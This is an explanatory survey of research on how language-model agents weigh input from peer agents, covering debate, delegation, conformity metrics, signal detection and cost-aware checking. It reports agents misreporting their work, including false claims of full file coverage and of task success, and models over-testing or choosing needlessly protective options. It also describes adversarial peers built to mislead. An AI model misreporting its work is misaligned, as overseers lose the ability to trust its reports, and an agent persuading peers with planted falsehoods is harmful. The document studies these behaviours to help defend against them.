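# Methods for Calibrating Language-Model Agents' Skepticism Toward Other Agents

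## Why agents need to judge what other agents tell them

A language-model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads its situation, chooses an action such as searching the web or editing a file, reads the result and chooses again. Agents can keep notes between steps and exchange messages with people and other agents. Developers increasingly put several agents on one task, so a good part of what an agent reads now comes from *peers*, which are other agents with no authority to command it. Peers are often useful but sometimes wrong. Calibrated skepticism means deciding whether to rely on a peer's input, check it or reject it based on how likely it is to be right and how much harm an error would do.

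### How agents pass input to each other

In *multi-agent debate*, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. In *What Do Agents Communicate?*, Chun and Ahmed (2026) ran a typical version with three agents and three rounds, which they call "collective refinement". An aggregation rule then turns the separate answers into one. Chun and Ahmed tried a simple vote, in which an agent may back any response including its own, and a consensus rule that ends the discussion once half of the agents agree. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), a survey of systems that combine several AI components, describes a more adversarial form of debate, in which one agent argues for a position, another argues against it, and a judge model decides when to stop and which response is correct.

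In delegation, a lead agent splits up a job, starts helpers (usually called subagents) and waits for them to report back. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, works this way. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, each subagent has its own context window, the stretch of text a model can read at once, and returns a result to the agent that called it. The lead therefore sees the conclusion but not most of the files, commands and false starts behind it. An experimental feature, agent teams, also lets the helpers message each other directly.

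Agents can also share information by writing it where other agents will read it. In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), agents have no direct contact or private memory and post every message on a common "blackboard". One agent checks the blackboard for contradictions, and another maintains the quality of the entries. Claude Code teams do this on a smaller scale, with a shared task list and, if the user asks for one, a document of findings. A claim in a shared file can remain after the session that produced it ends, so a later reader may be unable to question the agent that wrote it.

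An agent usually receives an argument from other agents, but much less often any sign that someone has checked it. Chun and Ahmed had a model label 41,330 recorded discussions, from debates and from chains in which each agent responds to the one before. Reasoning appeared in more than 90% of responses in most setups. Verification, meaning going back through the reasoning to see whether it holds, appeared in roughly 30% to 44% of responses in the adversarial debates and in fewer than 10% in collective refinement.

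### Answers, reports and instructions

A coding agent might have to fix an app that exits after one message instead of staying connected, a bug Anthropic uses to illustrate agent teams. A teammate writes to the agent: "The server timeout is zero, so the connection closes after the first reply. I set a longer timeout and the tests passed. Merge my patch."

That message contains an answer (the timeout is the cause), a factual report (the tests passed) and an instruction (merge the patch). The receiver could work out the answer by reasoning, given enough time and knowledge, but to find out whether the tests passed, it must see the test log or run the tests again.

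Developers use rank to settle which instructions an agent should follow. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says a lead agent should treat instructions in a subagent's output as information, not commands, just as it would instructions in documents or search results. Claude Code enforces a related rule in software. A teammate cannot approve a permission request on the user's behalf, and if Claude Code has denied it an action, it cannot get around the refusal by handing the action to another teammate. These rules don't prevent honest mistakes, such as a teammate wrongly blaming the timeout, because such mistakes don't overstep any authority. Methods for calibrating skepticism address the remaining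 question of whether agents' answers and reports are true.

Agents can misreport their own work, even though they should know what they did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files small enough to fit in each model's context window. They counted a file as touched if a single line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results. Even by that lenient standard, 67.9% of the runs missed at least one file. Of those incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, with 52.8% explicitly claiming complete coverage and a further 27.5% not disclosing the gap. Agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file.

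The researchers designed these scenarios to demand thorough reading because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, so the rates do not apply to agent work in general. The reports also went to a user rather than to another agent, but a lead agent reads the same sort of summary from its subagents. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to use subagents, coverage improved, but 83% to 100% of the incomplete reviews, depending on the model, still did not disclose the gap. They also quote Anthropic's admission that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

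*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) finds a similar pattern by comparing what agents claim with the state of the system they worked on. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, agents announced success in 75.8% of the attempts they failed. This figure covers only agent designs that signal completion explicitly. However, Anthropic describes its newer model Mythos 5.1 as less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task.

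### Gullibility and stubbornness

In the timeout example, suppose the teammate is wrong and the app exits because the code that saves each message crashes. An agent that accepts the diagnosis will change a harmless setting, report the bug as fixed and leave the crash in place. Other agents may then build on the "fix" and so spread the error through the group. This is *gullibility*, accepting peer input that is wrong.

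Now suppose the teammate is right, but the agent keeps to its own theory about the saving code. It leaves the correct diagnosis unread, or reads and dismisses it, and uses up its budget rewriting code that worked. This is *stubbornness*, which means rejecting correct input from a peer.

Long before language models, automation researchers warned against both relying too much on machines and failing to use them. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) trace the dilemma agents face when delegating work to this research. Accepting unreliable contributions risks spreading errors, but checking everything takes so much effort that delegation loses its point.

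A more skeptical agent may accept fewer wrong claims but reject more right ones, and this trade is easy to mistake for progress. If a teammate offers 100 diagnoses and 70 are right, an agent that accepts them all adopts 30 wrong ones. If the agent instead accepts half of them at random, on average it adopts only 15 wrong ones but rejects 35 right ones, so its total errors rise from 30 to 50. To reduce both kinds of error with the same teammate, the agent needs better *discrimination*, the ability to tell correct peer input from incorrect input, which is different from a general readiness or reluctance to change its mind.

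Counting errors also gives them equal weight, though they seldom do equal harm. A wrong patch to a payment system can do far more harm than an hour of wasted debugging. Chu and Huang point out that even a reliable peer's work may deserve a check if an error would be severe, and that checking an unreliable peer's work is of little use if the result could not change the decision.

Despite this trouble, peers may be worth listening to because they can challenge an agent's first explanation. Anthropic argues that a single agent debugging a problem tends to find one plausible explanation and stop looking. For the disconnecting app, it suggests using five teammates who pursue different theories and try to disprove one another's. Anthropic offers no measurements for this, but it is reasonable to think that an agent stuck on the wrong theory may need another agent to correct it. This only works if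 the agent accepts good objections and rejects bad ones.

### Why close reading is not enough

An agent often can't judge a diagnosis on its merits just by reading it carefully. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Context Learning* that agents in multi-agent systems routinely have to assess a peer's reasoning from a single response, even when they don't know enough to verify the claim. The teammate in the example may have read server logs that the receiver has never opened. To judge the diagnosis properly, the receiver would have to open the logs and trace the code, redoing the work it was supposed to get from the teammate. With a hard question in chemistry or law, even redoing the work may fail, because a model that didn't know enough to answer the question may also not know enough to grade an answer.

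Language models write wrong explanations about as smoothly as right ones, and Zhou and colleagues observe that a receiver can choose a confident fabrication over a short correct answer when it has mainly plausibility to judge by. Their adversarial tests show that convincing falsehoods take little effort to produce. They had a model introduce minor errors that led to a different answer, and used the results as the work of deceptive peers. A confident tone is not a reliable sign of knowledge either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was in fact unsure of.

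Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, found that an agent deciding on behalf of a group became less accurate as opposing arguments grew longer and as opponents became more numerous or more capable. Seeing the full record of a peer's actions doesn't reliably prevent errors either. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports that on AppWorld, models judging agents from such records took longer and more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success.

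An agent judging another agent's claim needs evidence beyond how persuasive the claim sounds. If a teammate blames a crash on a timeout, the agent could consider how often that teammate has been right before, check the log for the timeout, or have another agent reproduce the crash without hearing the diagnosis.

### Where skepticism can enter

Developers can supply that extra something at several points between the peer's claim and the receiver's action.

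| Point of intervention | What the developer changes | In the bug example |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers inside the model that determine how it responds | Training makes the agent less ready to accept a bare diagnosis and readier to accept a well-supported one |
| Prompt | The text the model reads before it acts | The prompt gives the teammate's past record on similar bugs |
| Message format | What a peer must send along with its claim | The teammate attaches the log line, a confidence figure and a signature |
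| Aggregation rule | How several answers become one | Five diagnoses go to a vote that gives the more reliable teammates more weight |
| Network | Which agents hear from which, and what stands between them | A verifier, an agent or program whose task is to check claims, tests the diagnosis before anyone else receives it |

Existing products already combine these measures. When one Claude Code agent messages another, the software labels the message as coming from another Claude session and not from the user, which is a change to the message format. In one Claude Code mode, a classifier also reviews each message before delivery and can block it, which is a change to the network. The label identifies who sent the diagnosis of the timeout, but it doesn't show whether the timeout is to blame.

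A developer who rents a model from another company can usually alter the prompt, the messages, the vote and the network without changing the model's weights. Changing the weights requires training, and three training terms come up repeatedly in work on skepticism.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already capable model on examples chosen for a particular purpose. Each round adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the desired kind of response more likely. To teach skepticism, the examples have to include agents that rightly change their position as well as agents that rightly keep it, or the model may learn to be stubborn.

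*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) fine-tunes a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one and discourages large departures from the original model. In a pair about the faulty app, the agent might ask for the server log in the better response and merge the patch without reading it in the worse one.

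*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The model writes several responses to one prompt, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the responses that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. What the model learns depends heavily on the scoring rule. Zhou and colleagues used GRPO to reward small models only for correct final answers, in groups where one peer was always right. The models learned to rely on their peers and did badly once every peer was wrong.

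## Measuring gullibility and stubbornness

To test how an agent handles peer input, researchers usually have it answer a question alone, show it its peers' responses, and then have it answer again. A change from a correct answer to a wrong one is a *harmful revision*, and a change from a wrong answer to a correct one is a *beneficial revision*. A single count of changed answers would mix the two, so each needs its own rate.

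### Resistance, receptivity and the net effect

*Resistance* (R) is the share of initially correct answers that an agent keeps after hearing from peers. *Receptivity* (U) is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects. A gullible agent has a low R and a stubborn agent has a low U.

Peers can only spoil answers that were right and only repair answers that were wrong, so their net effect also depends on p, the agent's accuracy when it works alone. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, derive the effect for KAIROS, their benchmark of simulated quiz contests:

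change in accuracy = (1 − p)U − p(1 − R)

Suppose an agent answers 70% of questions correctly on its own and, after hearing from other agents, keeps 80% of its right answers and corrects 40% of its wrong ones. Beneficial revisions add 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to its accuracy and harmful revisions subtract 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so its accuracy drops from 70% to 68%. This happens even though the agent corrects wrong answers at twice the rate at which it abandons right ones, because it started with more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones.

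The agent breaks even when U/(1 − R) = p/(1 − p), so a more accurate agent needs more resistance before listening improves its accuracy. At 70% accuracy, the right-hand side is about 2.33, so with R at 0.8 the agent would have to correct 47% of its mistakes. At 90% accuracy, it is 9, and an agent that gives up a fifth of its correct answers would lose accuracy even if it fixed every mistake. For an agent that is right half the time, the original R and U would raise accuracy by 10 points.

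R and U also depend on the agent's peers. If no peer knows the right answer, even a very open-minded agent will correct few mistakes. Lucky guesses affect the rates too, since an agent has little reason to defend a multiple-choice answer it guessed. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026), which charts the trade-off between the two rates, estimates that lucky guesses make up roughly 12% of correct answers on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and up to 57% on GPQA, a harder science test.

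### Discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perceptual decisions under uncertainty, separates an agent's discrimination from its general readiness to accept claims.

Imagine that an agent forms an impression of how convincing each peer claim is and accepts the claim if the impression passes some threshold. Correct claims are more convincing on average, but some wrong ones are convincing too. *Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how far apart the two groups of impressions lie, and corresponds to discrimination. The *criterion*, c, measures where the threshold sits, with a higher c meaning more caution. Both come from the hit rate H, here the share of correct claims the agent accepts, and the false-alarm rate FA, the share of wrong claims it accepts:

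d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

If the peer of the agent in the example always disagrees with it, and is right whenever the agent is wrong, then U is the hit rate and 1 − R is the false-alarm rate. The table compares this agent with one that has a higher threshold and one that judges claims better.

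| Agent | Wrong answers corrected (U) | Right answers lost (1 − R) | d′ | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 20% | 0.59 | −2.0 points |
| More cautious | 24% | 10% | 0.59 | +0.3 points |
| Better at judging claims | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | +5.0 points |

Caution halves the harmful revisions, but it also removes two fifths of the beneficial ones. The agent ends up about as accurate as if it had ignored its peers. If it were right only half the time on its own, the same caution would cut its gain from 10 points to about 7. A general instruction to be careful can therefore seem to help or hurt depending on how strong the agent is, without improving its judgment.

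There is some evidence that the two quantities can change independently in language models, though it concerns the decision to use a tool. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that scored 0.65 and 0.64 on a test of when to call a tool. One rarely called it, even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. The researchers then made models readier to act by adding a direction to their internal activations, and trained four models to imitate their own altered copies. This moved the criterion with no significant change in sensitivity. Training on correct answers raised sensitivity but also moved the criterion.

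Other adjustments can change both sensitivity and criterion. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) reports that temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, changes both. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a convincing record of an agent's work might make errors harder for a reader to catch, while a longer list of steps might raise more doubts and lead the reader to reject good work.

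### How unanimous peers change answers

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, compared harmful and beneficial revision in one experiment. They had each model answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets, first alone and then after seeing short messages from six simulated peers, such as "I go with (B)". In the mixed condition, three peers chose the correct answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one. In the other conditions, all six gave either the correct answer or the same wrong answer.

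Averaged over four models, all-wrong peers raised harmful revision from 15.6% in the mixed condition to 62.9%. All-correct peers raised beneficial revision from 32.7% to 51.5%. The averages hide very different models:

| Model | Harmful revision, mixed peers | Harmful revision, all wrong | Beneficial revision, mixed peers | Beneficial revision, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
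| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |

Qwen adopted the answer of almost any unanimous group, whether that answer was right or wrong. Gemma rarely changed its answers in response to other agents, so it kept most of its right answers and nearly all of its wrong ones.

Qu and colleagues give two reasons why misleading a model may have been easier than correcting it. The peers gave answers without explanations, which may be enough to make a model doubt itself but not to help it solve a problem it had failed. The questions a model initially missed are also probably harder than those it got right. The baseline may be a third reason. In the mixed condition the correct answer already leads with three votes, so all-correct peers extend its lead, while all-wrong peers erase it. The gap is much smaller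 when the final rates, 62.9% and 51.5%, are compared directly.

These are also small models from 2024, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the percentages are probably weak evidence about today's best systems. The study is more useful for evaluating common remedies, because it measures both kinds of revision.

The researchers gave some peers labels such as "team leader" or "research director". With mixed peers, one labeled peer raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered beneficial revision from 32.7% to 30.4%. In a separate test, the labeled peers all backed one answer and the remaining peers backed another. Increasing the number of labeled peers from one to five raised the rate at which models changed toward their answer by about 30 points when it was right and about 28 points when it was wrong, so the labels had a similar effect whether or not the answer was correct.

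Asking the models to think step by step cut harmful revision under all-wrong peers from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also cut beneficial revision under all-correct peers from 52.7% to 32.5%. The starting figures average the runs with and without labels. A prompt to reflect on the conversation and reconsider lowered harmful revision to 41.2% and beneficial revision to 33.4%. Both prompts mostly made the models more cautious. Under the signal-detection formulas, these averages imply that step-by-step reasoning raises c by about 0.6 and d′ by less than 0.2, while reflection raises c by about 0.5 and d′ by less than 0.1.

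Step-by-step reasoning and reflection seem to have made models more stubborn in different ways. A model that reasons step by step leaves its first argument in the conversation, and Qu and colleagues suggest that it then relies on that argument even when it is wrong. When all peers were correct, the share of wrong answers that models kept rose from 27.4% to 50.3% with step-by-step reasoning. Reflection tended to return models to their first answer. It undid 47.9% of harmful revisions and 29.8% of beneficial ones, so it was somewhat selective but still discarded many good corrections.

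Resistance and receptivity don't measure changes from one wrong answer to another. When all the peers were wrong, 56.8% of initially wrong answers switched to the peers' wrong answer, compared with 20.7% under mixed peers. These switches can still hurt a group that votes, because they may give one wrong answer enough votes to win.

### Changes that peers did not cause

When all six peers said only that they were unsure, the models in that experiment still changed 25.3% of their answers. Some apparent peer influence may therefore be a model's own inconsistency or its reaction to being asked twice.

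Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, the researchers asked each copy again in three separate ways: with no peer input, with the peers' answers, and with the peers' answers and reasoning. The version with no peer input is a *self-reflection control*, which shows how many answers would have changed anyway.

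With no peer input, 37% of answers changed, compared with 46.9% when the copies saw their peers' answers and 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning. The 37% applies only to questions on which the copies had already disagreed, where a model is likely to be unsure, and it varies widely by model. Without peers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%, although each figure covers the questions on which that model's own copies disagreed. The wording of the prompt also affects the rate. On a different set of questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

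Peers appear much less useful when self-reflection is used as a control. On the disputed questions, individual accuracy started at 36.9% and rose to 42.2% after self-reflection alone and 45.9% after the copies read their peers' reasoning, so the peers added less than 4 of the 9 points gained. Over all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was right 77.35% of the time after either self-reflection or full debate, but the debate used 57% more tokens, the chunks of text that models process and developers pay for.

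Some newer models are much steadier. On the spatial and physical reasoning tasks in *Geometric Parrots* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 abandoned correct answers at rates indistinguishable from zero when no peer was present, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 12.79% of items. The researchers subtract each model's no-peer rate before reporting a peer effect. Otherwise, GPT-5.6 Sol would look more gullible than it is.

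Another check is whether the changed answers match the peer's. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examined 82 cases in which a model answered correctly without a peer's message and wrongly with it. In 77 of them (94%), the model gave the peer's specific wrong answer. Errors from random confusion would have been more varied. Together with the self-reflection control, this suggests that peers do influence answers but cause only some of the changes researchers see.

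Hao and colleagues found that, among answers that stayed the same under self-reflection, 29.3% changed to a peer's answer after the copy saw its peers' answers. Of these 960 changes, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. These counts seem to contradict the finding that models are easier to mislead than to correct. When they compared only cases where a correction was possible and adjusted for how many peers shared the agent's first answer, copies adopted corrections 33.1% of the time and errors 24.4% of the time.

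The two studies used different models and groups, so their results can both be right. In Hao and colleagues' study, the peers were real copies of GPT-4o that disagreed naturally. Of the copies that were wrong at first and stable under self-reflection, 49.2% had no correct peer. In a further test, the researchers controlled the answers that initially wrong copies received from four peers. Final accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A low U can therefore result from a lack of correct peers as well as from a stubborn agent.

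Hao and colleagues also tried telling agents to be more independent. They first used the answer key to select copies that had started out right and were stable under self-reflection. Among the selected copies most at risk of following a wrong peer, the instruction cut harmful changes by 13.6 points and raised accuracy by 14.6 points. These copies had no mistakes to correct, so extra caution could do little harm. Because a real system would have no answer key, the researchers then stopped using it and targeted the fifth of all cases in which a copy seemed most likely to follow its peers. Harmful changes fell by 1.4 points and beneficial changes by 2.1 points, and accuracy did not detectably improve. The researchers could predict whether a copy would follow its peers much better than they could predict whether following would help.

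### What makes wrong peers persuasive

Ko and colleagues varied the peers instead of the instructions. One agent made a final decision after reading answers and short arguments from five peers. Some peers were adversaries told to argue for a particular wrong answer.

Accuracy fell most sharply once adversaries formed a majority. On science, technology and mathematics questions, GPT-4o scored 46.8% alone and 53.8% with five honest peers. With one adversary among the five, it scored 51.0%, with two 47.8%, with three 41.2% and with five 19.5%. Two adversaries therefore cancelled most of the benefit of asking for advice. A reasoning model, o4-mini, stayed accurate against a minority of adversaries but not against a majority. On one set of questions about race and ethnicity, where the correct response was that the text did not contain the answer, it scored 98.6% against two adversaries, 66.8%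 against three and 27.8% against five.

More capable adversaries usually lowered scores more. Qwen2.5-7B scored 29.9% on MMLU-Pro when three copies of itself argued for the wrong answer, and 22.6% when the larger Qwen2.5-14B replaced them. GPT-4o, a stronger model, lowered the score only to 25.2%. Ko and colleagues suggest that models may be more easily persuaded by arguments from models in their own family, which would be a problem for the many systems that run copies of one model.

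Longer arguments had a less consistent effect. When a single adversary's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 71.9% on questions about gender where the text clearly gave the answer. Its accuracy barely changed on those where the text left the answer open, and it fell by at most 2 points on MMLU-Pro. The effect of an argument's style depended on the model. Appeals to credibility or logic swayed Qwen2.5-14B on MMLU-Pro but had no extra effect on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

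The content of a supporting argument may matter more than its polish. Hao and colleagues gave three models the same wrong answers with different kinds of support, using questions chosen because GPT-4o was vulnerable on them. GPT-4o adopted 64.4% of the wrong answers when they came alone, 78.2% when they came with generic text that solved nothing, and 87.0% when they came with a plausible argument about the question. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, generic text lowered the rate from 20.0% to 11.8%, while a plausible argument raised it to 37.2%.

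Ko and colleagues measured only final accuracy, so their results don't separate resistance from receptivity. An agent that ignored all its peers would have done well against five adversaries without any skill at judging them. Nearly all the models they tested date from 2024.

Current models still follow a group, at least when the group's answer is plausible. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to choose a word to complete a sentence, and told them what up to ten invented participants had chosen. When the group picked a word that the model sometimes used when answering freely, the model chose it more often, by 22 percentage points with one participant and 49 with ten. The shift with ten participants ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini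 3.8 Flash. When the group picked a word far in meaning from the model's favorite, the average shift was zero.

Several words could reasonably fill each blank, so these shifts are not errors and do not yield an R or a U. They suggest that an outlandish claim is unlikely to fool a current model just because many peers repeat it. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou see more danger in a series of small, plausible steps, each supported by a few peers.

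## Deciding when a peer's work is worth checking

An agent that receives a teammate's patch can rely on it and merge it, check it first, help the teammate do better work, or take over and write the fix itself. Relying on the patch risks an undetected mistake, and checking it uses time and tokens. Helping takes effort now and is useful only if the teammate has more work to do. Taking over wastes whatever the teammate already got right. Resistance and receptivity don't account for these drawbacks, so an agent could do well on both measures and still spend most of its time and tokens on checks.

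On this view, calibrated skepticism means choosing the option with the lowest *expected loss*, the average loss across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

### What a check is worth

The *expected value of information* is the amount by which information would lower the expected loss from a decision, before subtracting any fee for it. A check has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever it revealed. Otherwise, the check is worth making when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. *Value-of-Information*, a Stanford teaching slide, adds that free information cannot leave a decision-maker worse off. This holds only if the decision-maker uses the information well, so agents can still lose accuracy by listening to their peers.

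Suppose the teammate's patch has a 30% chance of being bad. The agent could write a sound fix itself in four hours, or run a half-hour test that correctly classifies 90% of good patches and 90% of bad ones. The table shows the expected hours lost under each option, depending on how much damage a bad patch would do.

| Damage from a bad patch | Merge now | Test first | Take over | Cheapest option |
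|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 0.9 | 1.4 | 4.0 | Merge |
| 10 hours | 3.0 | 2.2 | 4.0 | Test |
| 100 hours | 30.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | Take over |

In the first row, merging a patch that was certain to be bad would still lose less time than replacing it, so no test result could change the decision. In the second, the agent merges the patch if it passes and takes over if it fails. The test takes half an hour and saves about 1.3 hours, not counting that half hour. In the last row, a patch that passes still has a 4.5% chance of being bad, for an expected loss of 4.5 hours. The agent would take over whether the patch passed or failed, so the test is again a waste.

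Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, prove that this pattern is general. As the damage from an error grows, the best choice moves from acting, to checking, to declining without a check, although checking is never the best choice if it uses too many resources. They study facts stored in an agent's own memory, but the same reasoning applies to a peer's claims. In their example, an agent can use a sixty-day-old address to ship printed documents but should confirm it before shipping something valuable.

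The best claim to check is the one where a check should remove the most errors, which may not be the most doubtful claim. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated what happens when nine workers vote on a yes-or-no question and a verifier can review about a quarter of the votes. The workers normally err 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases they share bad evidence. When the bad evidence misled each worker 90% of the time, checking the closest votes left 9.98% of the verdicts wrong, compared with 9.41% for checking at random and 6.73% for ranking the checks by how many errors they should remove. The ranking policy checked unanimous votes first, because one bad source could sway everyone and these votes were wrong 24% of the time. When the evidence misled each worker only 80% of the time, checking the closest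 votes was the right choice. The votes are synthetic, and a developer would need to know the error rates to tell which situation applied.

### A benchmark with known best decisions

Chu and Huang tested whether language models can make such choices. In each of their 324 scenarios, a model makes three consecutive decisions about imperfect partners, in settings such as conflicting advice, shared jobs and alarms. The prompt gives all the relevant information, including how often a partner succeeds, how its reliability may change and what each action costs. They could therefore compute the lowest-cost policy exactly and compare every choice with it.

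The calculation starts from the last decision and works backward:

Q_t(h, a) = E[c_t | h, a] + Σ_o P(o | h, a) × V_{t+1}(h, a, o)

V_t(h) = min_a Q_t(h, a), with V_4 = 0

Here h is the history so far, a is an action, c_t is the cost of the current stage, including fees and losses, and o is the feedback the agent might see next. Q is the expected total cost of taking action a now and choosing as well as possible afterward. It equals the immediate cost plus the average later cost over all possible feedback. V is the lowest Q among the available actions, and V_4 is zero because nothing follows the third decision.

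In one scenario, an agent must complete a job in domain X, then one in domain Y, then another in X. For each job, it can delegate to a partner for free or pay for a backup that never fails. Failure costs 4, 8 and 12 on the three jobs, respectively, and the backup costs 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5. In each domain, the partner has a 70% chance of being strong, which means it succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise it is weak and succeeds 30% of the time. After the first job, a software change may alter the partner's ability in X.

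If the partner succeeded at the first job, it has a 73.5% chance of succeeding at the last. Delegating the last job then has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, which is less than the backup's 3.5. If the partner failed, the chance is only 51% and delegating has an expected cost of 5.88, so the backup is better. The partner succeeds at the first job 72% of the time, so the last job costs 0.72 × 3.18 + 0.28 × 3.5 = 3.27 on average. Adding 1.12 for the first job and 2.24 for the second gives 6.63. An agent that starts with the backup has an expected total cost of 7.54, because its first job costs more and it learns nothing about the partner, so it uses the backup again for the last job. The feedback from delegating the first job lowers the expected cost of the last by 3.5 − 3.27 = 0.23, at no extra cost.

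Chu and Huang also wrote 36 pairs of controlled histories. In each pair, the model faces the same decision after each of two histories, which contain different evidence or arise under different rules. The best action changes in 31 pairs and stays the same in five. In the job scenario, for example, a failure in Y is no reason to stop delegating X, because the partner's abilities in the two domains are independent.

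The table shows how seven models did. The last two columns come from 74 scenarios in which the model first decides whether to buy a test. Buying one is best in 42 of them, and skipping it is best in the other 32.

| Model | All three decisions optimal | Both choices right in a pair (of 36) | Unnecessary tests (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 36 | 0 | 0 |
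| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 35 | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 34 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 29 | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 30 | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 29 | 14 | 5 |

The first column is a strict measure because a single error fails the whole scenario. Average accuracy on individual decisions ranged from 80.9% for Haiku to 99.0% for Sol. Some scenarios also failed for reasons unrelated to trust. An unreadable reply counted as an error and ended the scenario, so Qwen never reached 98 later decisions and DeepSeek never reached 82. Each unreadable reply skips at most two decisions, so these replies must account for at least a third of Qwen's failed scenarios and more than half of DeepSeek's.

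### Too much protection and too many tests

Models often reacted to evidence in the right direction but went too far. In one pair of histories, a partner working under a default contract either passes or fails a quality check. The default contract remains cheapest after a pass. After a failure, the agent should switch to a performance contract, which costs more but can get the partner to put in more effort. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a pass and an even more protective guaranteed contract after a failure. Both models changed their choice when they should have in all 36 pairs, so they would have scored perfectly on a test that measured only whether they responded to evidence. In signal-detection terms, they seem to have read the evidence correctly but set their threshold for trust too high.

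The seven models bought unnecessary tests far more often than they skipped worthwhile ones. They tested in 108 of the 224 decisions where skipping was best, and skipped in 21 of the 294 decisions where a test was worth buying. In these scenarios, the model could test either of two partners and knew that one of them might later change. All but one of the 108 unnecessary tests went to the partner that would stay the same. Choosing that partner makes some sense, because what the agent learns about it remains true, but the information was not worth the price of the test.

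Of the 108 tests, 61 had no value. They could make the agent more certain about a partner but gave it no reason to act differently, so they would not have lowered later costs. In 17 scenarios neither available test had any value, yet Sonnet bought one in 15 of them and Gemini in 12.

Other tests had some value, but not enough to justify their cost. In one scenario, an archive team can test a junior source of counterexamples for 0.30. The result lowers the expected cost of later decisions by only 0.046, so buying the test raises the expected total from 10.009 to 10.262, or about 2.5%. Six of the seven models bought it, and Sol declined. The mistake is easy to miss afterward because the later decisions can still be correct. Gemini, for example, made the best choice at every step after the source passed the test.

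### Learning from work and helping the right partner

An agent can also learn about a partner by assigning work so that the outcome shows who did what. In one route-planning scenario, reserving the routes of two advisers has an immediate expected cost of 1.837, compared with 1.860 for following one adviser. But an agent that reserves both learns only whether at least one route worked. Following one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which improves the next two decisions and lowers the total expected cost from 9.282 to 8.681. Chu and Huang found 15 scenarios in which accepting a higher immediate cost to get better feedback lowers the total. Sol chose the better feedback in all 15, Sonnet in one and Haiku in none.

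Seven of these scenarios have a counterpart in which the model can buy similar feedback in the form of an explicit audit. Sonnet made the best first choice in all seven audit versions and in none of the originals. Chu and Huang conclude that learning through work is a separate skill from being willing to check. But the audits were always worth buying, and Sonnet also bought 29 of the 32 tests that weren't worth buying, so its perfect score may reflect a habit of testing more than good judgment.

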